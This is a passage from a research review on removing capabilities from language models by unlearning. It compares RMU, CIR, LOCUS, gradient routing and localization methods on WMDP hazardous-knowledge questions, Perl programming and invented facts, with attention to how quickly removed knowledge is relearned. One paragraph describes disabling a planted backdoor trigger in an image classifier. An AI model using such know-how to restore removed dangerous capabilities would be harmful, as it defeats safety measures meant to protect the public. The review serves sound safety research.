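Facts can also be redundant. A model that has unlearned who Carl's grandmother is may still retain who his mother is and who her mother is, and can derive the answer from those facts. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that current methods handle such chains poorly. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) maps the facts from which a model could derive the target, then computes a minimum cut, which is a minimal set of facts whose removal breaks every derivation. Removing this set produced substantially deeper forgetting than removing the target fact alone. This is the clearest case of multiple pathways making removal harder, but the pathways are chains of reasoning, so they don't show how many components store each fact.

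The length of pathways may matter as well as their number. Cheng (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* that hard-to-unlearn items relied on longer pathways, closer to the end of the network, than easy ones. If pathways were simple chains, longer ones should be easier to remove because they could be broken in more places. The number of places to break a pathway is therefore not a good guide to difficulty.

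### WMDP and RMU

Much research on removing dangerous capabilities uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a 2024 benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. Researchers compare a model's score before and after unlearning, and use other tests to check what else it has lost.

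The researchers who created WMDP also introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It works on the residual stream rather than on the model's answers. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, give a version of its training objective for one or more layers. For a single layer, leaving out some rescaling, it is

loss = ‖h(unwanted) − c·u‖² + α‖h(wanted) − h₀(wanted)‖².

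Here h is the vector leaving the layer, h₀ is the same vector in the original model, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. On text about the unwanted topic, training to reduce this loss pushes the vector toward a meaningless direction, which removes information that later layers need. On other text, the second term keeps the vector close to its original value.

All later components read the residual stream, so RMU can disrupt many parallel pathways with one edit, without having to find each one. But those components may keep their original weights, so repairing the residual stream vector could restore all the pathways at once.

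*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) shows how much unlearning results depend on the text used. The researchers ran RMU on one model with two sets of artificial textbook chapters about biology, the second made without an intermediate planning step. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, and scores are percentages.

| Test | Original model | RMU, full procedure | RMU, no planning step |
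|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 67.5 | 30.9 | 27.3 |
| MMLU biology | 72.9 | 66.0 | 71.8 |
| MMLU medicine | 57.8 | 53.6 | 58.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 59.6 | 58.4 | 54.5 |

The first set hurt performance in ordinary biology more than in general knowledge. The second hardly changed performance in biology but lowered the overall score by five points. The overlap between dangerous and harmless biology in the original model is the same in both cases, so it can't fully explain which skills suffer.

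More recent methods do less damage to a model's other capabilities. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, lowered Qwen3-8B's average WMDP score from 62.1 to 38.9 percent and kept 95.8 percent of its performance on general tests. Training the whole model to do badly on the unwanted material gave a similar WMDP score but kept only 87.4 percent of it.

Das and Roy also found that the most important fifth of modules accounted for 47 to 58 percent of the total measured effect in three models, with the rest spread over a long tail. They scored each module both by removing its contribution from a working run and by adding it to a run without the hazardous content. The second method can reveal a backup that the first misses. Widening the edit in Qwen3-8B from 1 to 5 percent of the parameters lowered the WMDP score by only another 2.4 points, while retained performance fell from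 96.1 to 91.8 percent. Side effects accumulate as an edit reaches further into the tail, but this doesn't show that the tail contains backups.

### Entanglement and suppression

Unlearning can fail because of entanglement, where the same components support both the unwanted skill and wanted ones. The developer then either stops early and leaves the unwanted skill in place, or continues and damages the wanted skills too. Unlearning can also fail because of suppression, where the model learns not to produce the knowledge in the situations that training covered, but the information is still in its weights.

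| Explanation | Ablating one component of the original model | Side effects of removal | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Little damage to the skill | Grow with each pathway cut | Fast if a pathway is only weakened, slow if all are gone |
| Entanglement | Damages both the skill and related wanted skills | Appear as soon as the removal works | Fast, even from related material without the removed facts |
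| Suppression | Can show any pattern | Can be very small | Fast, and other tests may find the knowledge before any retraining |

All three explanations allow fast relearning, so a relearning test that only measures speed can't distinguish between them. A test is more informative if it varies what the model relearns from and measures which other skills return at the same time. More than one explanation can also be true at once, as when neurons back each other up on one fact and also store other facts.

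Training can suppress knowledge without removing it. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on invented biographies, then trained them to answer "I don't know" to questions about some of the people. The models could still complete those people's biographies with at least 98 percent accuracy.

RMU can have a similar result. Proud and Fram applied it to geography facts in two Qwen3 models. In the eight runs with the deepest edits, the models' accuracy at ranking completions fell to 47–60 percent. Yet when each candidate answer was rated separately, the true one still received the highest rating for every fact tested. All 24 versions of the edit also exceeded the study's limits on side effects, so the models had lost other abilities while keeping the facts.

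### Removing Perl from Qwen3-8B

Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, also tried to remove a practical skill, programming in Perl, which they chose as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous capability. The model wrote four programs for each of 33 problems, and they ran each program to check whether it worked. They required that success rates for Python and Bash each fall by less than 10 percentage points and that the loss on general text hardly rise.

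In one run, RMU was applied to all 36 layers. The original model solved 93.9 percent of the Perl tasks. Performance declined slowly for hundreds of training steps, then fell from 45.5 percent (60 of 132 tasks) to 11.4 percent (15 tasks) between steps 367 and 373.

With redundancy, performance could hold up while all of a capability's pathways weaken together, then drop when none of them is strong enough. Suppose five pathways each start with strength x = 1 and the output is 1 − (1 − x)⁵. Halving every pathway's strength lowers the output only from 1 to 0.97, but reducing each to a tenth lowers it to 0.41.

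But a series of steps with no backup can produce the same fall. Suppose a program works only if the model makes 50 choices correctly. At 98.4 percent accuracy per choice, about 45 percent of programs work. At 95.8 percent, fewer than 12 percent do. A small, steady decline in accuracy per choice therefore looks like a collapse when researchers count working programs. The same kind of threshold effect appears when they measure accuracy instead of logits.

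The method also affects how suddenly Perl performance falls. RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal vectors toward random noise, caused a sharp one-step fall in all eight runs. With NPO, which makes the target answers less likely than they were in the original model, only one of four runs showed a clear rise in Perl failures over two steps near the chosen stopping point. The NPO runs had lost only 8 to 15 percent of their Perl performance by then, so they may not have gone far enough to show a similar drop. Still, we can't infer how many pathways Perl has from a sudden fall alone.

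In a pilot run that edited only layer 6, performance declined smoothly and the failed programs still looked like Perl. But edits to three selected layers, or to all 36, led to empty or unfinished programs. Proud and Fram then ran five edits for each of six choices of layers and checked whether each run reached a point where the model had lost at least half of its Perl performance without exceeding the limits on side effects. All five single-layer runs reached such a point, but no wider choice of layers did so in more than two of its five runs.

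After each of the five clean removals, training on only eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance. Eight programs are too few to teach a model a language from scratch, so most of the knowledge needed for Perl must have survived, in Perl-specific weights or in weights shared with other languages.

That makes suppression the most natural explanation for the single-layer results. If Perl had fully independent pathways and the edit had cut only one, performance wouldn't have fallen by half. RMU may instead have corrupted the vector that all later layers read, and the eight examples may have been enough to repair it. Redundant pathways could still exist in those later layers, but they aren't needed to explain the results.

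The side effects of the wider edits suggest that Perl and Bash are entangled. Three of five new all-layer runs, which had a rule for stopping during training, damaged Bash too much before they had removed enough Perl. Proud and Fram then added Bash to the material that training was supposed to protect, but all five further runs still damaged Bash too much first. Protecting Bash was therefore not enough to separate it from Perl, though the two sets of runs were separate, so they don't show whether the protection made any difference.

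The study has several limits:

- The six-step fall comes from a single run.
- The researchers chose the clean stopping points afterward, from saved versions of the models.
- The choices of layers also differed in position, in the number of weights trained and in the strength of the edit, so the comparison does not isolate the number of layers.
- All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the skills were harmless.

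To help show whether redundancy contributed to the fall, researchers could also restore the original weights in one group of layers at a time after an all-layer edit. If restoring any one of several groups was enough to bring Perl back, the model would have several sufficient pathways. If Perl returned only when many groups were restored together, the layers would look more like steps in a chain.

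### Removing only what is specific

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) blame entanglement for most failures of unlearning. In their example, a model can become less likely to name Paris as the capital of France by losing that fact, the concept of a capital, or the habit of completing such sentences. In a small Llama model, the weight change that removed the fact about Paris also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 percent as much.

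The same weight change weakened the French fact much less when the sentence was in another language. The effect was 54 percent as strong in German, 48 percent in Spanish, 16 percent in Russian and 4 percent in Portuguese. This suggests that the model has partly separate routes to the same fact, which is some evidence of redundancy as well as entanglement.

CIR is designed to avoid damaging what facts have in common. The update to a weight matrix is the product of the activity entering it and the gradient at its output. Sondej and Yang use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to identify patterns shared by many of the training texts. They remove the average and these shared directions from both the activity and the gradient, then compute the update from what is left. This confines the update to patterns specific to the unwanted facts.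 They remove 24 shared directions from the activity and 36 from the gradient, but any number from 12 to 48 works about as well.

They tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B, using 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP that the model could answer better than chance. For each question, they generated three simple sentences containing the fact and trained the model to unlearn them until the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1 percent. At that limit, two established methods lowered WMDP accuracy by at most one percentage point, so they allowed those methods a 3 percent rise in loss.

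To test relearning, the researchers made the model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on 80 percent of them, and measured accuracy on the other 20 percent. CIR lowered accuracy after relearning by 80 times as much as the better of the two other methods in biology, and by 30 times as much in cybersecurity. These ratios exaggerate the difference because they divide by the other method's lasting effect, which was close to zero. A simpler version of CIR, without any training to protect wanted skills, left accuracy after relearning at 51 percent in biology and 41 percent in cybersecurity, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

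Some of the remaining accuracy may come from how the questions are written. Sondej and Yang examined 28 cybersecurity questions and found that the longest option was correct in 11 of the 21 whose accuracy rose after relearning, compared with one of the other seven. With so few questions, the comparison is suggestive at best.

The paper's best evidence for entanglement comes from 50 unlearning runs that damaged the model to different degrees. Relearning never raised accuracy above its level at the point in unlearning when the model's loss on wanted text had risen by 0.1 percent. Forgetting before that point lasted, but later forgetting was usually reversible. If unlearning works by breaking concepts shared with harmless biology, training on other biology facts will repair those concepts and bring back the unlearned facts.

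Redundancy doesn't naturally predict this pattern, because a surviving backup should keep a fact available whether or not the edit damages other skills. Suppression is harder to rule out, since training on other biology facts could also undo a general tendency to answer biology questions wrongly. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1 percent threshold by trial and error, so other models and datasets may have a different one or none.

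CIR's success is some evidence against strong redundancy, at least for isolated facts. The method changed only MLP layers and never searched for backups, yet much of the forgetting persisted after attempts at relearning. A skill such as programming may be different. Sondej and Yang warn that their approach assumes common patterns are irrelevant to the target, which is reasonable for a rare fact but not for a general tendency such as deceptiveness.

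Relearning can also build a new replacement. Sondej and Yang cite earlier work in which researchers ablated the neurons for a concept and models quickly relearned it by repurposing neurons with similar meanings. A single ablation test before relearning would find no backup in such a model, because none exists yet. Fast relearning therefore doesn't prove that a hidden pathway survived the removal.

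### Has anyone varied redundancy directly?

A limited search of the literature found no experiment that changes how many pathways can sustain a capability and then measures how hard the capability is to unlearn. The closest experiments vary the training text instead.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models facts about invented people, using either one sentence per fact or three paraphrases. When tested on new wordings, the models trained on paraphrases forgot facts as selectively or more selectively in 44 of 48 comparisons, though these came from 24 experiments scored in two ways and so are not independent. If each paraphrase had created a separate pathway, the facts should have been harder to unlearn. But paraphrases may help a model form one general representation of a fact instead of several separate ones, in which case the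 experiment reduced redundancy.

The same study found clearer evidence of entanglement. When each training passage mixed facts to remove with facts to keep, models usually forgot both at about the same rate. Choosing all the facts about a person for removal, so that no passage contained both kinds, made forgetting more selective in all 18 comparisons. Keeping the mixed passages but stating each fact in its own sentence also helped in all 12 comparisons. Each version contained the same number of facts, so the difference came from how closely the text connected them. Developers could therefore make later removal easier by keeping material they may want to remove separate from other material during training.

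Krishnan and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as others, with the wording changed each time. After gradient-based unlearning, one model answered fewer than 20 percent of questions about each group correctly. But its accuracy at completing the biographies was still about 20 percentage points higher for the more frequent ones. They found a similar effect of frequency in OLMo-7B, a larger model with public training data.

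This does not necessarily conflict with the paraphrase result. The frequent biographies had more varied wording, but they also had far more total exposure, and the two studies measured success differently. Wu and colleagues compared how fast wanted and unwanted facts disappeared, while Krishnan and colleagues looked for knowledge that remained after the model stopped giving the answers. More exposure could strengthen one pathway or create several, and neither study measured which happened.

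Both studies also have limited bearing on knowledge that a large model acquired during its original training. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that, in two models that process images and text, facts added by fine-tuning collapsed in the first pass of unlearning, while facts from the original training faded much more slowly. In *PULSE* (2025), which also tests models of this type, unlearning fine-tuned facts reduced general ability by at most about 10 percent, but unlearning original knowledge reduced it by more than 90 percent. *PULSE* attributes the damage to the similarity between the knowledge being removed and the knowledge meant to be kept. Experiments on recently added facts may therefore underestimate entanglement.

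Researchers could test this directly in a small network. They could train several versions that perform a task equally well but have one, two or four pathways that are each sufficient for it, and confirm the number with joint ablations. They could then apply the same unlearning method to each version until performance on the task fell to the same level, and compare the side effects and how quickly each version relearns the task. To separate redundancy from entanglement, they would also need to vary how much each pathway contributes to a second task that the network should keep.

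## Does locating a capability first make removal work better?

Locating a capability first has helped in some experiments, mostly with narrow targets such as one class of images or a set of facts. In other experiments, editing randomly chosen parts of the network worked about as well.

Wanted and unwanted skills are often entangled, so editing the whole network is likely to harm both. If developers knew which components carry the unwanted skill, they could edit only those, and might remove more of it with less harm to other skills. Researchers call the search for these components localization.

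### A sufficient circuit need not be a necessary one

A set of components is sufficient for a behavior if the behavior survives ablating everything else, and necessary if ablating the set destroys the behavior. Removing a capability requires finding a necessary set, but many circuit-finding methods are designed to find a sufficient one. In the toy network where either A or B is enough, A is sufficient but not necessary, so ablating it alone changes nothing.

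*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) measured both properties in a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 MLP neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at any position, which makes the neurons unusually easy to interpret. For each of 16 prompts, the researchers added neurons to a circuit until it could reproduce at least 95 percent of the model's probability for the next word, with all other neurons set to zero. They succeeded within 50 neurons on 15 prompts, with a median of 12. They also ablated each circuit in the full model. The table gives both results for six prompts, as shares of the original probability.

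| Next word | Neurons in circuit | Circuit alone | Circuit ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| cry | 15 | 0.989 | 0.009 |
| better | 10 | 0.973 | 0.044 |
| eat | 11 | 0.956 | 0.198 |
| read | 10 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
| treasure | 12 | 0.954 | 0.606 |
| mirror | 3 | 0.961 | 0.905 |

The circuits for "cry" and "better" are sufficient and necessary. The circuit for "mirror" is sufficient but hardly necessary. Even after the researchers enlarged it to 20 neurons, ablating it left 63 percent of the probability.

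Korznikov and colleagues attribute such cases to redundant pathways. That may be right, but a probability near its ceiling can barely change even when the loss is large. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), reverse the S-shaped curve that compresses probabilities near 0 and 1. For "mirror" they are about 6.9 in the intact model, 3.2 with only the three neurons and 2.2 without them. Ablating the three neurons therefore removed about two thirds of the log-odds, although the probability fell only from 99.9 to 90.4 percent.

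Setting every MLP neuron to zero would help decide between the two explanations. If the effects add in log-odds, the result should be about 3.2 + 2.2 − 6.9 = −1.5, a probability of 18 percent. A much lower probability would mean that the three neurons and the rest of the network each compensate when the other is removed.

### Behaviors that depend on a few neurons

Some behaviors in larger models also depend on small groups of neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used ten million prompts to search Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions, then tested each group on new prompts. One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Ablating these six changed the model's predictions greatly (median KL divergence 4.99),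 while ablating six random neurons usually had almost no effect. The researchers then kept the six, plus four general-purpose neurons that rank among the most important in their layers on more than 20 percent of all prompts. Ablating the other 86,006 MLP neurons in those six layers produced a divergence of only 0.053.

The six neurons are partly redundant. In a further test with the other MLP neurons in those layers still ablated, removing any one of the six left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the two most important raised it to 0.65, removing a third raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, however, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ranking neurons by single ablations would therefore find the critical neuron in the copying group but miss all six in the "an" group.

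Most behaviors did not reduce to groups this small. On 10.3 percent of prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. The groups mostly complete common phrases, suppress particular words or handle formatting. Only 3.7 percent retrieve information or compute something, which is closer to what a dangerous capability would require. Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last position in each prompt, so they would have missed mechanisms that span several positions.

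### Cases where localization helped

One of the clearest successes is in an image classifier. Shah and colleagues wanted a ResNet-50 to forget the class "chain-link fence". They fitted their additive model, COAR, to images of fences and to images of other things, then scored each filter with

score = (average effect on fences − average effect on other images) / standard error.

A high score means ablating the filter should hurt recognition of fences more than of other objects. Ablating the eight highest-scoring of 22,720 filters lowered accuracy on fences from 66 to 20 percent and left accuracy on the other classes almost unchanged. The edit had a similar effect on sketches and other unusual images. The edit worked even though the additive model explains less than half of the variance when filters are removed at random. A model can therefore be good enough to choose an edit without predicting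 damage accurately.

The researchers used the same method to disable a planted trigger. They had trained a small classifier on images in which a blue square often marked airplanes, so adding the square to other images lowered accuracy from 89 to 37 percent. Ablating 25 filters raised accuracy on those altered images to 84 percent.

But 20 percent accuracy is far above chance for a classifier with 1,000 classes, and Shah and colleagues report no relearning test. Ablating eight filters leaves the other weights unchanged, so a little retraining might restore accuracy on the class.

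When developers remove facts from a language model, the stage of processing they edit seems to matter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) compared two ways of locating the components a model uses to recall which sport an athlete plays. The first, output tracing, looks for the components with the largest effect on the final answer. The second looks for the MLP layers that retrieve the fact and add it to the residual stream. For the second method, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the residual stream at each depth and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest.

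They then trained only the chosen components so that the model would give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, while trying to preserve its other facts and its performance on general text. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and gave each method the same number of weights to edit. They also trained random components, all MLP layers and the whole model.

Editing the retrieval layers gave the most robust results. The edited models were less likely to give the true sport in multiple-choice questions. After retraining on half of the edited facts, they recovered the other half slowly or not at all. Edits based on output tracing often did no better than editing the whole model, and sometimes did worse. An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (2024), reports that automated localization methods allowed smaller edits but made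 them much less robust.

A plausible explanation from Guo and colleagues is that the components with the largest effect on the answer are often the ones that extract the fact and put it into the required format. If an edit breaks only those components, the athlete's sport remains in the residual stream and a different question can still retrieve it by another route, so the edit has suppressed the fact without removing it. However, most of these experiments replaced a fact with a false one, and the competing answer may make the change more durable than deletion would.

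*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports evidence for the same conclusion from two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed the weight vectors that encode a concept. Directly ablating those vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less susceptible to adversarial attacks.

### LOCUS and hazardous knowledge

Das and Roy tested localization on the hazardous questions of WMDP. Their method, LOCUS, has three stages:

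1. It pairs each hazardous prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, swaps activity between the two runs, and narrows the search from layers to individual weight matrices. It then selects about 1 percent of the weights in the most important matrices.
2. It finds the directions in which activity differs between hazardous and harmless prompts, and removes those directions except where ordinary tasks use them too.
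3. It trains the selected weights to do worse on hazardous material, while avoiding changes that would affect ordinary tasks.

Localization contributed to the initial result. For small sets of modules, editing those LOCUS selected generally lowered WMDP accuracy much more than editing random sets of the same size. The gap narrowed for larger sets, as expected, because a large random set is more likely to include important modules. When Das and Roy removed one stage at a time, removing localization worsened the balance between forgetting and side effects the most.

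The edits also reduced the model's knowledge of one hazardous subject with little effect on another. Removing biology from Qwen3-8B lowered its biology score from 64.8 to 37.8 percent, but its cybersecurity score fell only from 61.7 to 61.2 percent. These scores don't measure how much harmless biology the model lost, which is where entanglement would be most likely to appear.

To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned the edited models on 100 biology questions. These are the WMDP biology scores for Qwen3-8B, in percent:

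| Unlearning method | Before relearning | 10 steps | 25 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the whole model | 38.9 | 52.4 | 61.0 | 64.5 |
| Editing internal representations | 42.3 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| LOCUS | 37.8 | 40.1 | 44.5 | 58.4 |

After 25 steps, the LOCUS model had regained about 25 percent of its lost accuracy, compared with 85 percent for the model whose weights had all been trained. After 100 steps, the figures were 76 and 99 percent. LOCUS therefore slowed the return of the knowledge but did not prevent it.

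The slower return may not be due to localization, because LOCUS differs from the other methods in several ways. The comparison with random modules covered only the initial forgetting. Applying all three stages to random modules and then retraining those models would show whether the location of the edit affects relearning.

### Cases where random sites did as well

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran the most direct test of whether location matters. They tried to make two models forget a tenth of 4,000 questions about invented authors. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activity, to the residual stream. The researchers treated these vectors as where facts are stored.

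In the first experiment, they ranked the vectors with three published localization methods and edited either the top 10 percent or a random 10 percent. They measured forgetting when each model had 95 percent of its general ability left, so that no method could look better just by doing more damage. Less negative scores mean better forgetting.

| Vectors edited | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
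| None | −20.37 | −21.10 |
| Random | −14.87 | −14.13 |
| Activations | −16.84 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | −15.97 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | −16.61 | −15.17 |

Random vectors did best in both models. The localization methods might have found the wrong places, and Lee and colleagues had to adapt two of them to score whole vectors. They therefore ran a second experiment in which they knew where the facts to be removed had entered the model. They first trained a model only on the facts to keep, then taught it the other facts while allowing only a random 10 percent of the vectors to change. Finally, they tried to remove those facts by editing either the same vectors or a different random 10 percent.

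Knowing the true location made no clear difference. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, unlearning scored better with the true location in nine comparisons and with a random one in seven, and no difference was statistically significant.

The reason may be that all neurons write into the same residual stream, so other neurons can learn to cancel what the original ones write. Lee and colleagues found some support for this. When they trained the random vectors to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model that had never learned the facts, the match was about as close as when they trained the true vectors.

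Cancellation would leave the original facts in the weights, so removal at the true location might do better on a relearning test even though it does not score better on forgetting and retention. Lee and colleagues did not measure relearning in their comparisons. The facts also entered the model artificially, and facts learned in ordinary training may be stored differently.

This result is compatible with the benefit Guo and colleagues found. Both regions in the second experiment were scattered through the whole network, so the experiment compared different neurons, not different stages of processing. Removal may work better when an edit reaches the layers that retrieve a fact, regardless of which neurons it changes within those layers.

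The second experiment also avoids a circular argument that *LACUNA* (2026) describes. If researchers use one localization method to define where a fact is stored, and then grade a second method against it, they learn only whether the two methods agree. *LACUNA* provides a test whose designers fix the storage location, down to individual weights, before the model sees the data.

### Four localization tests by Proud and Fram

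Proud and Fram, whose attempts to remove Perl appear in the previous section, also tried four ways of locating facts or concepts before removing them, but none clearly beat the alternatives.

| Method | Model and target | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 67-million-parameter model, 34 facts | No clean removal in 204 attempts | Failed |
| tPD | Qwen3-1.7B, film directors | Accuracy fell from 90% to 66–70% before related facts suffered | No better than an untargeted edit |
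| PISCES | Gemma-2-2b, Harry Potter and Ireland | Resisted relearning, but so did several random edits | Inconclusive |
| Embedding resets | 67-million-parameter model, 27 facts | Recall fell to 6%, then returned to 77–82% | Inconclusive |

VPD splits a model's weights into pieces that a researcher can delete separately. Proud and Fram added a training goal that rewarded pieces whose deletion removed one fact and spared the rest. Weak edits left the fact in place, and stronger ones damaged the model's recall of other facts or its performance on general text. The same pieces were sometimes selected for different facts, as one would expect if the facts are entangled.

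The related method tPD splits up only part of a model. Deleting the pieces it found was more selective than deleting random pieces, clearly in one run and slightly in another, so the method had located something relevant. But deleting them lowered accuracy by only 20 to 24 percentage points before it damaged related facts. Untargeted RMU lowered accuracy by about 70 points, but the researchers had not checked its side effects at that level of removal, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

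PISCES uses learned features to choose which weights to edit. Retraining restored the target knowledge in most of the comparable RMU models but not in the PISCES models. When Proud and Fram applied the same kind of edit to randomly chosen features, several of those models also resisted relearning, even though they had initially lost less of the target knowledge. The way PISCES changes weights may therefore make recovery harder whichever features it targets. For both PISCES and LOCUS, slow relearning is weak evidence for localization unless models edited at random sites relearn faster.

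The last method erased the vectors that represent particular names. Copying in the corresponding vectors from another model restored most of the facts. The facts may have survived deeper in the network, but the copied vectors also contain knowledge. Copying them into a model trained on text without those names raised recall from 3 to 60 percent. The method also needs a separate token for each name, and only 1 of 307 names checked had one in Qwen3.

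### How the studies compare

| Study | Target | Comparison with random sites | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | One image class | Not reported | Not reported |
| Guo and colleagues | Facts | Better | Slower or absent |
| Das and Roy | Hazardous knowledge | Better initial forgetting | Slower, but substantial |
| Lee and colleagues | Invented facts | No better | Not measured |
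| Proud and Fram | Facts and concepts | Mixed or inconclusive | Inconclusive |

Narrow targets seem easier to remove. An image class has its own output and often its own visual patterns, so a few filters can matter much more for it than for anything else. Facts about athletes are also narrow, and they all pass through the same retrieval step. Hazardous biology is much broader, and LOCUS left some of it in place, since scores were still well above chance.

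None of these studies tests localization on a practical skill. WMDP tests knowledge, and the Perl experiments compared different layers without first locating the Perl capability. But a dangerous capability may well be a practical skill that shares many steps with other skills.

### What a convincing test would include

A better experiment would combine checks that these studies mostly ran separately:

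1. **Choose the site in advance.** Researchers should locate the capability on one set of prompts, fix their choice, and evaluate it on others.
2. **Ablate the site before editing it.** Ablating the whole set shows whether it is necessary. With the set still ablated, conditional co-ablation can reveal components that become important only then. Researchers should then ablate these together with the original set.
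3. **Edit matched random sites.** These should have the same number of weights, in the same layers and types of component, and receive the same edit. If the chosen site beats all of 19 random ones, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 20. A second group of random sites in other layers would show whether the choice of layers matters.
4. **Compare edits at equal side effects.** Every edit should stop at the same loss of wanted abilities, including the skills closest to the target.
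5. **Ask in several formats.** Proud and Fram trained models to refuse questions about film directors, then removed the refusals. The models named the right director at most 46 percent of the time but ranked that director first of four at least 94 percent of the time, though the two tests used different films. For a practical skill, researchers should also run the model's work to see whether it succeeds.
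6. **Calibrate the relearning test.** Researchers should retrain on some items and test on others, starting from models that have lost equal amounts. The same retraining should restore a model that has only suppressed the knowledge, or its failure elsewhere means little. It should also run on a model that never had the knowledge, to show how much the retraining teaches from scratch.

Numerical precision can also distort a relearning test. Developers often release models in a 16-bit format that rounds each weight, which can erase small changes. In one of Proud and Fram's tests, retraining on eight examples at a low learning rate restored some of a model's ability to write Perl, but 82 percent of the gain disappeared when they evaluated the model in 16-bit form. With a learning rate at least ten times higher, almost all of the gain remained. Researchers who tried only low learning rates could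 therefore wrongly conclude that the capability was gone.

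## Can a network be trained so that a capability can be removed cleanly?

Networks can be trained so that a capability is largely removable, at least in small models. Researchers have trained networks to keep an unwanted skill in its own set of neurons, and deleting those neurons removes most of the skill. Others have left the relevant text out of training, so the model never learns the skill. With either approach, the skill is far harder to relearn than after edits to a finished model, but developers must decide before or during training which skills to remove.

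### Deciding where a network learns something

Normally, every training example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these changes. When an example concerns the unwanted topic, the whole network still helps to make the prediction, but in selected layers only a designated group of neurons learns from it. For language models, the procedure has three steps:

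1. **Expand.** Add new neurons to the selected layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch. On chosen words in unwanted text, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on wanted text to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They counted a story as unwanted if it mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, as about a fifth did. To imitate imperfect labeling, they left some of these stories unlabeled. They compared routing with filtering, which discards the labeled stories and trains on the rest. Whenever labels were incomplete, routing removed more of the unwanted capability than filtering did, even after they retrained the models on 64 forest stories. But routing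 also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to how much text they had routed. When labels were complete, filtering resisted retraining best.

In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, training routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text from WMDP and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The rest of the network had evidently come to depend on them for more than virology. After 32 training steps on ordinary text and a short retraining on two WMDP examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology text, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The model had therefore lost some virology, but the deletion also caused general damage that further training mostly repaired.

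### Why unlabeled examples can end up in the same place

Developers could leave unwanted text out of the training data if they can label it, so routing is useful mainly because it can also capture text that nobody labeled. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They propose that the labeled examples build useful features in the designated neurons, and that these features then help to predict similar unlabeled text, which leaves less error for the other neurons to learn from.

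In a toy example, the designated part contributes a, the rest of the network contributes b, and the prediction a + b should equal 1. Training on an unlabeled example changes a and b by the same amount, which is proportional to the remaining error, 1 − a − b. If both start at zero, they end at 0.5 each, and deleting the designated part leaves half of the skill. If labeled examples have already raised a to 0.9 while b is still zero, the remaining error is only 0.1. Training splits this equally between the two parts, which end at 0.95 and 0.05, so deleting the designated part leaves 5% of the skill.

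This works only if the designated part is active on unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, which uses one module for text labeled as unwanted and another for everything else. An unlabeled forest story goes only to the second module, which has to learn the skill by itself (b rises to 1 in the toy example). As expected, deleting the first module had no effect unless every forest story was labeled.

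Absorption can also extend to related concepts. In a 303-million-parameter model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one position in the residual stream. Afterward, the words most closely aligned with that position included "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas". This breadth helps when the labels cover only part of a dangerous subject, but it could also cause deletion to remove harmless related knowledge.

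### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method so that the rest of the network learns to work without the designated part. Their version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in every layer and treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Parts used for the prediction | Weights that change |
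|---|---|---|
| Labeled unwanted | Whole network | Designated part only |
| Labeled wanted | Everything except the designated part | Everything except the designated part |
| Unlabeled | Whole network | All |

After training, they set the designated weights to zero.

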